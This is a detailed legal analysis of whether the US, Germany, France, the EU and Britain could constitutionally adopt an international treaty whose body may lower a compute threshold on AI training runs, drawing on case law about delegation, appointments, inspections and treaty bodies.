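The nondelegation doctrine limits how far Congress may hand lawmaking power to others. Critics would apply it to a statute that made the Director-General's figure binding on companies:

1. The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress.
2. Congress may let officials fill in the details of a law if it sets the policy and the limits of their authority.
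3. Officials who do this are carrying out the law, which is the executive branch's job.
4. The Director-General does not belong to the executive branch, and the President cannot dismiss whoever holds the post without China's agreement.
5. A binding figure from the Director-General would therefore be legislation by somebody other than Congress.

Defenders reply that Congress often adopts rules that others write, including future rules. One federal statute applies each state's criminal law, including later amendments, to military bases and other federal land in that state. The Supreme Court upheld it in *United States v. Sharpnack* (1958). Another statute makes it a crime to import fish or wildlife taken in violation of foreign law. In *United States v. Rioseco* (1988), a federal appeals court rejected the argument that this statute gave legislative power to the Bahamas.

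These cases help, but in them Congress only borrowed criminal law that Texas makes for Texas and rules that the Bahamas makes for its own waters. The Director-General would be setting a limit for American companies, knowing that American prosecutors would enforce it.

### The phone fund and the tariffs

The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for delegating too much to the executive only twice, both times in 1935. One of those statutes let the President approve codes of conduct for whole industries with almost no guidance. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a campaign group challenged the statute behind a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. American phone companies pay into the fund at a rate that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets each quarter, which was 25.2 percent in early 2022. The group argued that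 Congress had given away its taxing power because the statute set no maximum rate.

Justice Kagan, writing for six of the nine justices, upheld the fund under the usual test, which requires Congress to supply an "intelligible principle" that makes clear both the policy and the boundaries of the agency's authority. The statute told the FCC to raise a "sufficient" amount, which ruled out raising too much as well as too little. It also described the subsidised service as "evolving" with technology, and Kagan thought Congress could hardly have done otherwise. A statute that told an agency to lower a compute threshold as training methods improved would be similar.

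The case also dealt with private help to the agency, because a private company forecasts the fund's income and costs. In 1936 the justices had struck down a law that let some coal producers set hours and wages for the rest of their industry. In 1940 they upheld one that let boards of coal companies propose prices to a federal agency. Kagan put the phone fund in the same category as the 1940 law. Outsiders may recommend a figure if it takes effect only with the agency's approval, however rarely the agency disagrees. Justice Jackson doubted that a separate rule against private delegation exists, and Emory Law's *SCOTUS Analysis* takes the same view.

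By the same logic, the Director-General could supply a number if an American official had the power to accept or reject it, though the majority was considering a private company and did not discuss treaty bodies.

Justice Kavanaugh joined the majority and added that the nondelegation doctrine has an even smaller role in national security and foreign policy. He was much more worried about independent agencies, whose heads the President cannot freely dismiss, because voters then have nobody to blame for a bad decision. A Director-General whom the United States chooses jointly with China would be a more extreme case of this problem.

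The Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) concerned tariffs that President Trump had imposed on imports from all trading partners under a 1977 emergency law. Six justices held that the power to "regulate" imports did not include a power to tax them. They were interpreting the statute, and Kavanaugh pointed out in dissent that none of his colleagues had relied on nondelegation. Still, the opinions show how the justices might divide over a delegation that touches foreign affairs:

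- Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett wanted clear authorisation from Congress for so large a power. They refused to relax this demand because tariffs affect foreign relations, since the President has no peacetime tariff power of his own.
- Kavanaugh, with Justices Thomas and Alito, would give the President more latitude in foreign affairs. By his count, six justices would not demand specially clear wording there, because the other three reject that demand everywhere.
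- Thomas, writing alone, would apply the nondelegation doctrine only to rules under which people can lose life, liberty or property. Congress could hand most of its other powers, including power over foreign trade, to the President outright.

Thomas's theory has attracted attention because it would narrow what counts as legislative power. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, finds support for it in the broad powers that early Congresses gave the President. Gorsuch objected that Article I lists Congress's powers without dividing them into two classes. He added that the House had refused on nondelegation grounds to let the President choose postal routes, a power that posed little threat to anyone's liberty.

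Even Thomas's theory would do little to support a compute cap. His example of a power that Congress must keep is making rules for interstate trade that carry fines or prison. Under his approach, Congress could probably let the President decide which AI chips may cross the border, but not how large a domestic training run must be before it is punishable by prison.

Both rulings concern power that stayed inside the United States, and in the phone case the agency never really gave it up. The latitude in foreign affairs exists largely because the Constitution gives the President a special role there, so it is hard to see why that latitude should extend to a decision the President does not make.

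### The methyl bromide case

The closest precedent on treaty bodies is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, decided in 2006 by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The case concerned methyl bromide, a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests before planting and that damages the ozone layer. In 1997 the parties to the Montreal Protocol required developed countries to stop producing and consuming it by 2005, except for uses the parties agreed were critical. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) exempt critical uses "to the extent consistent with the Montreal Protocol".

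In February 2003 the United States asked for about 10,000 tonnes, divided among sixteen uses. The parties deadlocked that November and called a special meeting for March 2004, where they approved 8,942 tonnes. Up to 7,659 tonnes could be newly produced or imported, and the rest had to come from existing stocks. The parties also said countries should allow new production only if stocks were insufficient and only after taking every feasible step to reduce use.

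The EPA's December 2004 rule allowed the full 7,659 tonnes, although American stocks seem to have been at least as large as the year's allocation. It also let farmers without a critical use draw on those stocks. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued. Its expert expected the new production to cause more than 10 deaths and 2,000 cases of skin cancer. NRDC argued that the Clean Air Act required the EPA to follow the Protocol, that the Protocol let the parties set the terms of an exemption, and that those terms therefore limited what the EPA could allow.

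The judges ruled against NRDC, holding that the parties' decisions were not "law" under the Clean Air Act and that federal courts could not enforce them. Judge Randolph's opinion gave three main reasons:

- If the decisions were law, Congress would have either delegated lawmaking to an international body or let other countries help amend a treaty without the Senate. The judges did not hold that this would be unconstitutional. They chose an interpretation of the statute that avoided the question.
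- Nothing in the Protocol suggested that later agreements about exemptions would bind domestic courts. The Protocol contained only an "agreement to agree", and the conditions filled a gap in the text instead of interpreting it.
- The parties met again after the EPA issued its rule and did not object to it, so they apparently saw the conditions as a matter for negotiation.

Randolph imagined a treaty in which the United States, Germany and France promise to save fuel. If their representatives later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, nobody would think that American law had changed. His example is somewhat easier than the real case, because it involves no statute, whereas Congress had told the EPA to stay consistent with the Protocol.

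The opinion is also hard to reconcile with the exemption. The Protocol banned methyl bromide except to the extent that "the Parties decide to permit" its use, so the EPA needed the March 2004 decision before it could exempt anything. The EPA had stayed within the agreed tonnage, and it is unclear how the judges would have ruled if it had allowed 10,000 tonnes of new production. Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) questioned whether such decisions are only political commitments.

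The judges left open whether formal adjustments to the Protocol, such as the 1990 decision to phase out CFCs, are enforceable. Both sides agreed that the exemption decisions were not adjustments. The Clean Air Act defines the Protocol to include "adjustments adopted by the Parties", so NRDC would have had a better case if the EPA had ignored an adjustment. But for methyl bromide, Congress had tied the American phase-out to the treaty's schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998, so a later adjustment could not automatically tighten the phase-out. Judge Edwards agreed with the result but stressed that the judges had not decided whether an international tribunal's judgments would bind American courts.

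Lowering the Strict Threshold would be more like an adjustment than an exemption decision, because the MIRI draft sets the number and expressly lets a treaty body change it. If Congress also defined the agreement to include later thresholds, judges could no longer avoid the constitutional question by reading the statute narrowly.

### Officers whom the President did not appoint

The Appointments Clause requires the President to appoint senior federal officers with the Senate's consent. Congress may let the President, the courts or the heads of departments appoint junior ones. The argument against a treaty body is:

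1. Anyone who holds a continuing post with significant authority under federal law is an officer of the United States.
2. A statute that gave legal force to the Director-General's limits would give the Director-General such authority.
3. The United States and China would appoint the Director-General together, which is not a method the clause allows.
4. The Director-General therefore could not exercise that authority.

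The first premise comes from *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), in which the Supreme Court stopped congressional leaders from choosing members of the commission that enforces election law. John Yoo made a similar argument in 1998 against the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose international inspectors can enter American factories.

Defenders answer that the Director-General would hold an office under a treaty, not an American one. But if this argument always worked, Congress could escape the clause by giving power to people outside the government. The argument is more convincing when the outsider deals only with governments. Under the MIRI draft, however, a Chinese inspector could stop an American company from starting a run of 2 × 10^22 FLOP by withholding written approval.

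Congress could largely avoid the problem by requiring an American licence for such runs. The inspectors would report to a federal official, who would issue or refuse the licence. China could still complain if the official ignored its inspector, but the company would be obeying an official appointed by the President or a department head.

### Judgments from outside the courts

Article III of the Constitution gives the federal judicial power to courts whose judges serve for life. Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council can find a violation and require the surrender of hardware. Critics would argue that:

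1. Only a federal court may finally decide that a company has broken federal law and must give up its property.
2. If American judges had to enforce the Council's findings without reviewing them, the Council would be making that decision.
3. The Council's members are governments, so they lack the independence that Article III guarantees.

The reply is that the Council would judge whether the United States had kept a promise, and that American courts have never had the sole power to decide such disputes between countries. The Jay Treaty of 1794 sent claims by British creditors and American shipowners to mixed commissions. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) the Supreme Court let the President move American companies' claims against Iran out of federal courts and into a tribunal in The Hague.

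Those tribunals mostly settled claims against governments. NAFTA went further by letting panels from two countries replace American courts in reviewing extra duties on goods sold below cost. McGinnis thinks these panels may well have been unconstitutional. Challengers sued over them at least twice, but the D.C. Circuit dismissed the cases in 1997 and 2006 without deciding whether the panels were constitutional.

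An AI statute can avoid this risk. If the Council found that a company had exceeded the threshold, the Justice Department could bring a case in federal court and offer the Council's report as evidence. The judge or jury would then decide whether the company had broken the American statute. This would take longer than the draft's deadlines allow, but a judge can order the company to pause a run while the case continues.

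### Searches of data centres

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. The objection to the draft's inspections has these premises:

1. The amendment protects businesses as well as homes, and the government usually needs a warrant if the owner refuses entry.
2. A treaty cannot authorise a search that the Constitution forbids.
3. The draft requires a country to open a site within 24 hours of a call for a challenge inspection, and it does not mention a judge.

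The Supreme Court applied the warrant rule to safety inspections in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), after an Idaho plumbing and electrical business turned away a federal inspector. But the government can get an administrative warrant without suspecting a particular business of an offence, if it shows that it chose the site under a neutral inspection plan.

That should cover routine visits to data centres. The Court has also allowed inspections without a warrant in closely regulated trades, but in 2015 it counted only four (alcohol, guns, mining and scrapping cars), so a government can't safely assume that AI would qualify.

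Challenge inspections are harder because they start with another country's accusation. The Senate's warrant condition on the Chemical Weapons Convention requires a criminal warrant for them, so a judge must find probable cause. A judge can act within 24 hours, but China might not want to reveal how it learned about a secret training run. If the judge refused the warrant as a result, the United States would be in breach of the MIRI draft. The chemical weapons treaty avoids this problem by letting a government take account of its constitutional rules on searches when it gives inspectors access, and an AI treaty could copy that clause.

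### Where scholars divide

In a 2000 article that Bradley and Kelley quote, Julian Ku defined an international delegation as a transfer of "constitutionally-assigned federal powers" to an international organisation. On that definition, almost any binding decision by a treaty body looks suspect, because the body is using power that the Constitution gave to federal institutions. In *Taming Globalization* (2012), Ku and Yoo argued that treaties should not normally take effect in American courts without a statute, so that elected officials control how international law enters domestic law.

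Curtis Bradley made a narrower proposal in 2003, that courts should presume an international body's decisions are not self-executing, leaving Congress to bring them into domestic law. This presumption fits both the methyl bromide case and *Medellín*. It would also settle most practical disputes, since few treaties clearly give a body's decisions domestic force. But it does not resolve what a judge should do if Congress expressly gives such decisions domestic force.

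David Golove and Edward Swaine would generally allow the United States to accept an international body's future decisions. Golove argued in 2003 that the treaty power can support such delegations and that critics were reading limits into the Constitution that it does not contain. Swaine added in 2004 that delegation can serve the Constitution's purposes, because the separation of powers exists partly to stop anyone from accumulating too much power, and an international body with a limited task spreads power more widely.

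Swaine's argument works best where the alternative is a President acting alone. It is weaker for an AI threshold, because U.S. companies would answer to an official whom American voters could not remove. McGinnis makes this point about international bodies generally, and also expects their work to be less open to scrutiny than a domestic agency's. McGinnis would still allow binding delegations, but only by a treaty that two thirds of the Senate had approved. That would make delegations rarer and better considered, although it would not help voters who disliked a decision the body made ten years later.

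### Three ways to implement a lower threshold

Suppose again that the Director-General lowers the Strict Threshold from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP on 1 March. Congress could have chosen one of three ways to apply the new limit to American companies. The last column of the table shows how much compute a developer would have needed on the day of the decision to match a run at the old limit at the end of the delay. It assumes, as Scher and colleagues do, that training efficiency triples each year.

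| Method | Objections it answers | Objections that remain | Delay | Effective size of a run at the old limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The statute adopts the treaty body's number automatically | None fully | Nondelegation; Appointments Clause | None, apart from publication | 10^24 FLOP |
| A federal agency must adopt the number by order | Appointments Clause; most of the nondelegation objection | Whether an agency with no real choice is deciding anything | A day if Congress plans for it; over a year in one drug case | Up to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
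| Congress votes on each change | Nondelegation; Appointments Clause | None of these | Thirteen months for methyl bromide | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

None of the three settles the objections about searches and judicial power, which depend on how the government inspects sites and punishes violations.

**Automatic adoption.** Congress would ban any run above whatever limit the treaty currently sets. Courts would be more likely to accept this if the statute stated the purpose of changes and confined them to a range, such as 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP. Requiring the American member of the Executive Council to approve permanent changes before they took effect would also help. That member would be a federal official, so this would resemble the phone fund, where outsiders propose a figure and an American agency accepts it.

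Approval by silence would be weaker than explicit approval. The FCC's rate counts as approved if the agency does nothing for fourteen days after publishing it, but Justice Kagan accepted this because the agency had already reviewed the figures. An emergency order is the most vulnerable to legal challenge, because it would bind companies before any American official had agreed to it.

**Adoption by an agency.** Congress already has an agency adopt international decisions on drug control. Under section 811(d) of Title 21 of the US Code, if a treaty in force in October 1970 requires control of a drug, the Attorney General "shall issue an order" controlling it. The Attorney General can skip the scientific findings and hearings that the law normally requires, but still chooses the schedule that best carries out the obligation. The duty covers new listings under the 1961 drug convention, so a vote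 by the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs leads to an American rule, but an American official has to issue it.

Congress was more cautious about the 1971 convention on psychotropic substances. The health secretary must invite public comments before the Commission votes on a drug, and the secretary's recommendation binds the American delegate. After a vote for stricter control, the government checks whether existing law already meets the treaty's requirements. If it doesn't, the ordinary scheduling process can begin, and the Attorney General can issue a temporary order if that process would not finish by the treaty's deadline.

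The drug law has worked for decades, though not always quickly. The Commission voted to control the synthetic opioid U-47700 in March 2017, and the United States issued its permanent order in April 2018. The delay did little harm because a temporary domestic ban already covered the drug.

Courts have also prevented the government from using the treaty to avoid choices that American law assigns to American officials. In 1977 the D.C. Circuit held that the Attorney General still needed a scientific evaluation of cannabis where the 1961 convention allowed the drug to be placed in more than one schedule. In *Touby v. United States* (1991) the Supreme Court upheld a separate power to ban dangerous new drugs temporarily. That power required thirty days' notice, and an emergency order under the MIRI draft would last no longer than that.

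An AI statute could let the commerce secretary issue a temporary order the same day if the new limit was within the range Congress had set and the Director-General had followed the treaty's procedure. For ordinary changes, the department could take public comments before the American member voted, as the health secretary does for psychotropic drugs. Most of the delay would then come before the international decision.

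Congress would still have to decide how much freedom the secretary has to reject new limits. A law that let the secretary reject any of them would easily satisfy the nondelegation doctrine, but a rejection might put the country in breach of the treaty. Requiring the secretary to adopt every limit would keep the country in compliance, though a court might see little difference between that and automatic adoption. Section 811(d) shows a workable middle position, in which the official must act but has some choice about how.

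**Congress could vote on each new decision.** This is the safest method constitutionally, but also the slowest. The parties to the Montreal Protocol changed the methyl bromide schedule in September 1997, and Congress did not adopt the new dates until October 1998. That vote was fairly easy because the new dates gave American farmers four more years than the existing rules did. A vote to stop a training run at one of the country's most valuable companies would be harder. Congress could adopt rules that require a quick yes-or-no vote, as it has done for trade agreements, but either house can change its own rules and let the deadline pass.

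Congress could combine the methods by letting the agency adopt limits down to 10^22 FLOP and requiring a congressional vote for any lower limit. The order of 1 March would then reach companies within a day.

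## Constitutional limits in Europe and China

German law lets parliament approve a treaty that will change later if the programme it approves is definite enough. Germany's Constitutional Court has developed this rule over more than thirty years, mostly in cases about the European Union. The objection that a treaty is a blank cheque rarely invalidates anything in international law, but under this rule it can invalidate the statute by which Germany joins the treaty.

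The German constitution, the Basic Law, requires parliament to approve by statute any treaty that governs the country's political relations or deals with matters that only a statute can regulate. An AI treaty would need such a statute. *Ratifizierung völkerrechtlicher Verträge, die im Widerspruch zum nationalen Recht stehen* (2026), a paper by parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), places disarmament treaties in the first group. A cap on private training runs would also fall into the second. The approval statute authorises ratification and gives the treaty the domestic force of an ordinary statute.

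Article 24 of the Basic Law also lets parliament transfer sovereign powers to an international organisation by statute. The Director-General's orders under the MIRI draft would bind only governments, but Article 24 could still apply to them. In November 1983 the Green party's parliamentary group challenged the government's consent to American nuclear missiles on German soil. The Greens lost, but according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 18 December 1984* (1984), a transfer can occur even if the organisation can't take measures with direct legal consequences for individuals.

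### From Maastricht to the trade committees

The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 created the European Union and planned a common currency. In a complaint against the German approval act, the Federal Constitutional Court (1993) reasoned from the right to vote:

1. Citizens influence public power by electing the Bundestag.
2. If the Bundestag gives away powers without specifying them, the vote loses much of its meaning.
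3. The approval act must therefore specify the powers transferred and the programme for using them.
4. Significant later changes to that programme are not covered by the act. They do not bind in Germany, and German authorities may not apply them.

The treaty passed this test because the EU could use only the powers its members had given it. Each further step towards the currency depended either on conditions that parliament could foresee or on new approval by the government, which parliament could influence.

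Two German cases about NATO show how far a treaty can develop without a new vote. In April 1999 NATO's leaders adopted a Strategic Concept that provided for military operations in crises where nobody had attacked a member. The PDS, a left-wing group in the Bundestag, argued that the government had in effect amended the 1949 treaty. The Federal Constitutional Court (2001) accepted that this was an important expansion of NATO's tasks, but found no amendment because the Strategic Concept had no ratification clause, used general language and obliged no member to join an operation. The court held that the government would exceed its authority only if it departed from the treaty's "essential structural decisions" or from the aim of keeping the peace. The Federal Constitutional Court (2007) later rejected a similar complaint about sending German forces to Afghanistan.

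This standard is generous, and it rests partly on checks that an AI treaty might lack. The Bundestag could question ministers, refuse funding and vote on every deployment of troops. A lower compute threshold would impose a binding duty immediately, and under the MIRI draft no German minister would have voted for it.

The Treaty of Lisbon contained "bridging clauses", which let EU governments move a subject from unanimous to majority voting without ratifying a new treaty. The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 30 June 2009* (2009) recognised that a law approving a treaty can only outline a programme, because international institutions develop a will of their own. But it prohibited giving an institution the power to determine its own powers. Under the judgment, Germany must not agree to a treaty clause that amounts to a blanket authorisation, unless the clause can be read more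 narrowly and Germany adopts domestic safeguards.

The judges upheld the treaty but struck down part of the accompanying German legislation, and barred Germany from completing ratification until parliament had a larger role. Under the replacement law, Germany's representative must vote against certain changes unless parliament has first approved them by statute. The judges did not require a statute where a bridging clause covered only subjects the treaty had already described precisely, but parliament still had to take part in some other way.

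The same judgment set out two kinds of review. In ultra vires review, the judges ask whether an EU body has exceeded the powers that member states gave it. In identity review, they ask whether its act violates the unamendable core of the Basic Law, which includes human dignity and democracy. Only the constitutional court can declare an EU act inapplicable in Germany on either ground.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court first found an EU act ultra vires in 2020. The European Central Bank (ECB) had been buying large quantities of government bonds since 2015, and the EU's Court of Justice had approved the programme in 2018. In *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020), the German court criticised the bank for failing to show that it had weighed the programme's economic side effects, for example on savers and house prices. The judges also refused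 to follow the EU court's ruling because they considered its review too undemanding. Germany's central bank would have had to stop buying after three months, but the ECB supplied documents that satisfied the Bundestag, and the purchases continued.

Three days after the judgment, the EU court restated that it alone can find that an EU institution has broken EU law, as European Sources Online's *BVerfG Judgment regarding ECB’s Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP)* recounts. The two courts do not agree on who should settle the dispute, as Schmitt's followers would predict. The practical lesson for AI is that a Technical Body would be much harder to accuse of exceeding its mandate if it published its reasons for a new threshold, including the costs it had considered.

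The closest case to an adjustable threshold concerns CETA, the trade agreement between the EU and Canada. Its Joint Committee, headed by Canada's trade minister and the EU's trade commissioner, can amend most of the annexes and protocols, which make up the largest part of the agreement. The text was unclear about whether such changes needed the parties' approval, and EU member states had no seats of their own on the committee. More than 190,000 people joined the complaints.

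In October 2016 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declined to block CETA's provisional application. The court later noted that it had said governments could counter the danger posed by the treaty's committee in various ways, for instance through an agreement between EU institutions (Federal Constitutional Court, 2016). Fifteen days after the October ruling, the EU's member governments recorded that they would settle any position for the committee by common accord, which gave Germany a veto. The court then rejected the complaints (Federal Constitutional Court, 2022). It doubted that the committee's decisions would have enough democratic legitimacy without the veto, but because Germany had one, the court did not have to decide the question. The ruling covered only provisional application. In January 2024 three German organisations announced a new complaint against ratification that again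 challenged the committees, according to Agence Europe's *Three German NGOs lodge a constitutional appeal against ratification of CETA* (2024).

### A movable FLOP limit in Germany

As written, the MIRI draft would probably fail the German test. Its Executive Council could amend any article and bind Germany to the change without German ratification, which is very close to the power to change its own founding rules that the Lisbon judgment prohibits. Domestic safeguards could not fix this, because they rely on parliament's ability to instruct a German representative, and Germany would have no representative on the Council.

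Defenders of the draft could cite the UN Security Council, whose decisions bind Germany even when it has no seat, or the ozone treaty, which can bind Germany to limits it voted against. The Basic Law expressly allows Germany to limit its sovereignty by joining a system of collective security. These are good reasons to doubt that every binding decision needs German consent. But Germany does vote on ozone limits, and neither the Security Council nor the parties to the ozone treaty can rewrite the treaty they act under by decision.

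A power with a fixed range would have much better prospects. If the treaty let the Technical Body move the Strict Threshold only between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and only to offset better training methods, the Bundestag would know the strictest limit it was accepting and why the threshold would fall. If training efficiency tripled each year, the threshold would reach the bottom of the range in a little over four years, about one parliamentary term. A later Bundestag would then vote on any lower threshold.

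The range that parliament chose would not remove the doubt raised in the Canadian case, because that doubt was about who decides. A German vote on permanent changes would reduce the doubt, and a veto would reduce it further, but giving every party a veto would slow the treaty down. The judges might accept a thirty-day emergency order without a German vote, since it would be brief and within the range. No German ruling deals with such an order.

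Germany already has a domestic procedure that an AI statute could copy. Its 2007 act on the International Health Regulations lets the government bring later amendments into force by ordinance, as long as they serve the stated scientific purpose of preventing the cross-border spread of disease. In 2024 the health ministry drafted such an ordinance for the 2022 amendments (Bundesgesundheitsministerium 2024). The larger 2024 amendments went to parliament as a full approval act, and Germany formally rejected them in the meantime. At a Bundestag hearing in 2025, Villarreal counted Germany among twelve states that had rejected them. The rejection kept the amendments from binding Germany before the Bundestag voted for them on 6 November. The MIRI draft has no opt-out that Germany could use in this way.

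Opponents complained that the 2024 health amendments gave the World Health Organization legislative and executive power and surrendered German sovereignty. Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, declined to hear the case in its *Nichtannahmebeschluss* (2026) because they had not shown any unconstitutional transfer of powers. Since the complaint failed for lack of argument, the order offers little guidance on a body with real power to bind.

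Punishing a company for exceeding the new limit would raise a separate problem. In 2016 Germany's constitutional court struck down a criminal penalty in a beef-labelling law because the law let a ministry decide which breaches of European rules were crimes. A German AI statute would be safer if parliament itself defined the offence and the range of possible thresholds.

If Germany's constitutional court ruled against a threshold, German authorities could not apply it, but Germany would normally still be bound by it internationally. The court can largely prevent this conflict by reviewing the act approving the treaty before the President signs the act. Complainants can challenge the act once parliament has passed it, without waiting for ratification.

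### France's essential conditions

France also reviews treaties before it joins them. Under Article 54 of its constitution, the President, the prime minister, the head of either chamber, or sixty members of either chamber can send a treaty to the Constitutional Council. If the Council finds a conflict, France must amend its constitution before it can ratify the treaty. A conflict exists if the treaty contradicts a constitutional rule, endangers constitutional rights, or undermines "the essential conditions for the exercise of national sovereignty".

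The Council has never published a full list of these conditions, but its decisions give a fair idea. In April 1992 it objected to three parts of the Maastricht Treaty: the common currency, majority voting on visa policy, and voting rights for other EU citizens in French local elections. Parliament amended the constitution in June, and voters approved the treaty in September with 51 percent of the vote.

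The French Constitutional Council's 1997 decision on the Treaty of Amsterdam bears more directly on adjustable thresholds. The treaty allowed EU governments, after five years, to move asylum and immigration policy to majority voting without ratification by national parliaments. The Constitutional Council found that this conflicted with the French constitution, even though the move required unanimity, and France amended its constitution again in 1999. A treaty can therefore conflict with the French constitution because of what it allows others to do later.

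In January 1999, France's Constitutional Council raised an objection to the International Criminal Court's statute that would also apply to AI inspectors. The statute lets the prosecutor question witnesses and visit public places in some circumstances without French officials present, and the Council held that this undermined the essential conditions of sovereignty. It also objected that the statute ignored the French President's immunity and could override French amnesties and time limits on prosecution. In response, France added one sentence to its constitution that July, allowing it to recognise the court's jurisdiction "as provided for by the treaty signed on 18 July 1998".

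France might well be able to accept a fixed cap on training runs without amending its constitution. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1995 without an amendment, though nobody asked the Constitutional Council to review that treaty. Under the MIRI draft, however, American and Chinese inspectors would decide whether a French laboratory could start a run, and two foreign governments could rewrite the agreement. The Council would very likely require an amendment for that. Limiting the threshold to a narrow range would weaken the objection, and it is also uncertain whether regulating large computers affects an essential condition for the exercise of national sovereignty.

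Amending the constitution is a more complete remedy in France than in Germany. The French constitution expressly protects only the republican form of government from amendment, and the Constitutional Council generally defers to whoever has the power to amend. But both chambers must pass the same text, and then either the voters or three fifths of parliament in joint session must approve it. The wording would also matter, because a sentence modelled on the one for the International Criminal Court would clearly cover the treaty as signed, but opponents could dispute whether it covered a change the Executive Council made to the treaty ten years later.

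### What the EU could accept as a party

The EU could probably join an AI treaty, at least for civilian models, because it already regulates them. Its members would almost certainly join too, since the AI Act excludes military uses and national security remains their responsibility. The EU would need new legislation to carry out a ban, because the Commission's power to change the Act's threshold under Article 51(3) would not be enough.

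Before the EU joins a treaty, a member government or an EU institution can ask the Court of Justice for an opinion on it. If the opinion is adverse, the EU can't join unless the parties change the treaty or the members change the EU's own treaties. The judges' main concern is what they call the autonomy of EU law, which means that no outside body may give binding interpretations of EU law or decide how power is divided between the EU and its members.

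In *Opinion 1/91* the Court of Justice blocked the first draft of the agreement creating the European Economic Area, which extended the single market to neighbouring countries. The draft set up a new court to interpret rules worded almost identically to the EU's. That court would also have had to rule on whether a matter belonged to the EU or its members in order to decide which "contracting party" was responsible for it. The judges accepted that, in principle, the EU may submit to an international court. They approved the revised agreement after the negotiators dropped the new court.

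*Opinion 2/13* (2014) stopped the EU from joining the European Convention on Human Rights on the terms then proposed, although the EU's own treaty requires it to join. Under those terms, the human rights court in Strasbourg could have ruled on foreign-policy acts that EU judges have no power to review, and on how responsibility was divided between the EU and a member state. Critics thought the EU judges were protecting their own position. The judges' concern about divided responsibility is still reasonable, because an outside ruling on it can effectively shift power between the member states and the EU.

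*Opinion 1/17* (2019) shows how a treaty can avoid these objections. In it, the Court of Justice approved CETA's investment tribunals after Belgium asked for its opinion. The tribunals apply the agreement and may consider EU law only as a fact. They must follow EU courts' interpretation of that law and cannot bind those courts. If an investor brings a claim, the EU decides whether the EU or a member state is the defendant. The Court also stressed that the tribunals could not question the level of public protection the EU had chosen democratically.

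Under these rulings, the Technical Body could probably interpret "training run" in the AI treaty, but not the same words in an EU regulation. If the Executive Council accused both the EU and France of failing to stop a run, it would have to let the EU and France settle which of them was responsible. An EU member that brought a complaint against another under the treaty might also break EU law. In 2006 the Court of Justice ruled against Ireland for suing Britain, then an EU member, over a nuclear plant before a law of the sea tribunal. The court held that EU members must settle disputes about EU law in the EU's own courts.

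It is less clear whether the EU could accept a body that can change the limit itself. *Opinion 1/17* concerned tribunals that award money, and the judges feared that repeated awards would push the EU to weaken its rules. A body that can only tighten a cap would push the EU toward stricter rules, but it would still take the choice away from EU institutions. The power would be easier to defend if the treaty fixed the range within which the body could move the limit and gave the EU a vote on the body.

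A new limit could also apply to companies sooner in the EU than in the United States. In *Sevince* (1990), a case about a Turkish worker in the Netherlands, the Court of Justice held that individuals can rely directly on a treaty body's decisions if they are clear and unconditional. That reasoning may not help a government enforce a limit against a company, because those decisions gave individuals rights, whereas a limit imposes a duty. Treaty drafters can also rule out direct reliance, as they did in CETA.

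### Kadi and the rights of those affected

EU courts can review an EU measure even when it carries out a decision of the UN Security Council. In October 2001 a committee of the Security Council put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people linked to al-Qaeda. The EU carried out the decision by freezing his assets in Europe. Nobody showed Kadi the evidence or gave him a hearing.

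A lower EU court thought it could review the measure only against a few fundamental rules of international law, since UN members must obey the Security Council. The Court of Justice overruled it in September 2008. The Court reviewed the EU regulation that carried out the Security Council's resolution, but not the resolution itself, and annulled the regulation as far as it concerned Kadi, for violating his rights to a defence, to effective judicial protection and to property. It left the regulation in force for three months so that the EU could correct the procedure. The EU listed Kadi again, and he won again in 2013, a year after the UN had removed him from its list.

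Critics objected that Europe was putting its own constitutional rules above the UN Charter, and that other regions could do the same with worse motives. But the ruling added to the pressure that led the Security Council to create an ombudsperson in 2009 for people on the list. It shows that an international body can keep the power to decide quickly if those affected get reasons and a real hearing soon afterwards.

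*Kadi* applies less readily to a general cut in the FLOP limit than to an order aimed at one laboratory, because lawmakers don't normally have to hear every company before they change a general rule. But if inspectors refused a French laboratory's training run based on secret American intelligence, the laboratory could challenge the EU measure that enforced the refusal, and judges would want to see at least a summary of the evidence. If they annulled the measure, the treaty would still be binding, so France might have an international obligation that EU law prevented it from meeting.

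### Britain's control over later changes

In Britain the government makes treaties, but a treaty cannot change domestic law without an Act of Parliament. The House of Lords, then the highest court, confirmed this in 1989 when it ruled that creditors of a collapsed international tin organisation could not use the treaty that created it to make member governments pay its debts. If Britain joined the MIRI draft but Parliament passed no Act to implement it, a laboratory in London could lawfully ignore the Strict Threshold.

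Parliament's control over ratification is weaker. A 2010 statute normally requires the government to lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days. The House of Commons can repeatedly delay ratification by voting against it, but ratification needs no vote in favour. Most later decisions by a treaty body are not subject even to this procedure. The statute excludes decisions made under a treaty unless they amend it, and a change that takes effect automatically needs no ratification. A new threshold could therefore bind Britain internationally before Parliament had discussed it.

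Parliament can also give later changes automatic force in domestic law. Since 2015, British shipping law has let ministers make regulations that refer to an international rule as amended from time to time, so a change agreed at the International Maritime Organization can take effect without a new regulation. An AI statute could allow the same for changes to a FLOP limit. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament for delegating too much, so the American and German objections would have no direct equivalent in Britain.

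Judges would still read a vague delegation narrowly. In 2010 the Supreme Court quashed orders freezing the assets of suspected terrorists. Ministers had made the orders under a 1946 Act for carrying out Security Council decisions, but the Act's general words did not authorise such severe interference with individual rights. Parliament quickly passed emergency legislation to restore the freezes. A British AI Act should therefore state the powers of search and seizure it needs, rather than let ministers do whatever the treaty requires.

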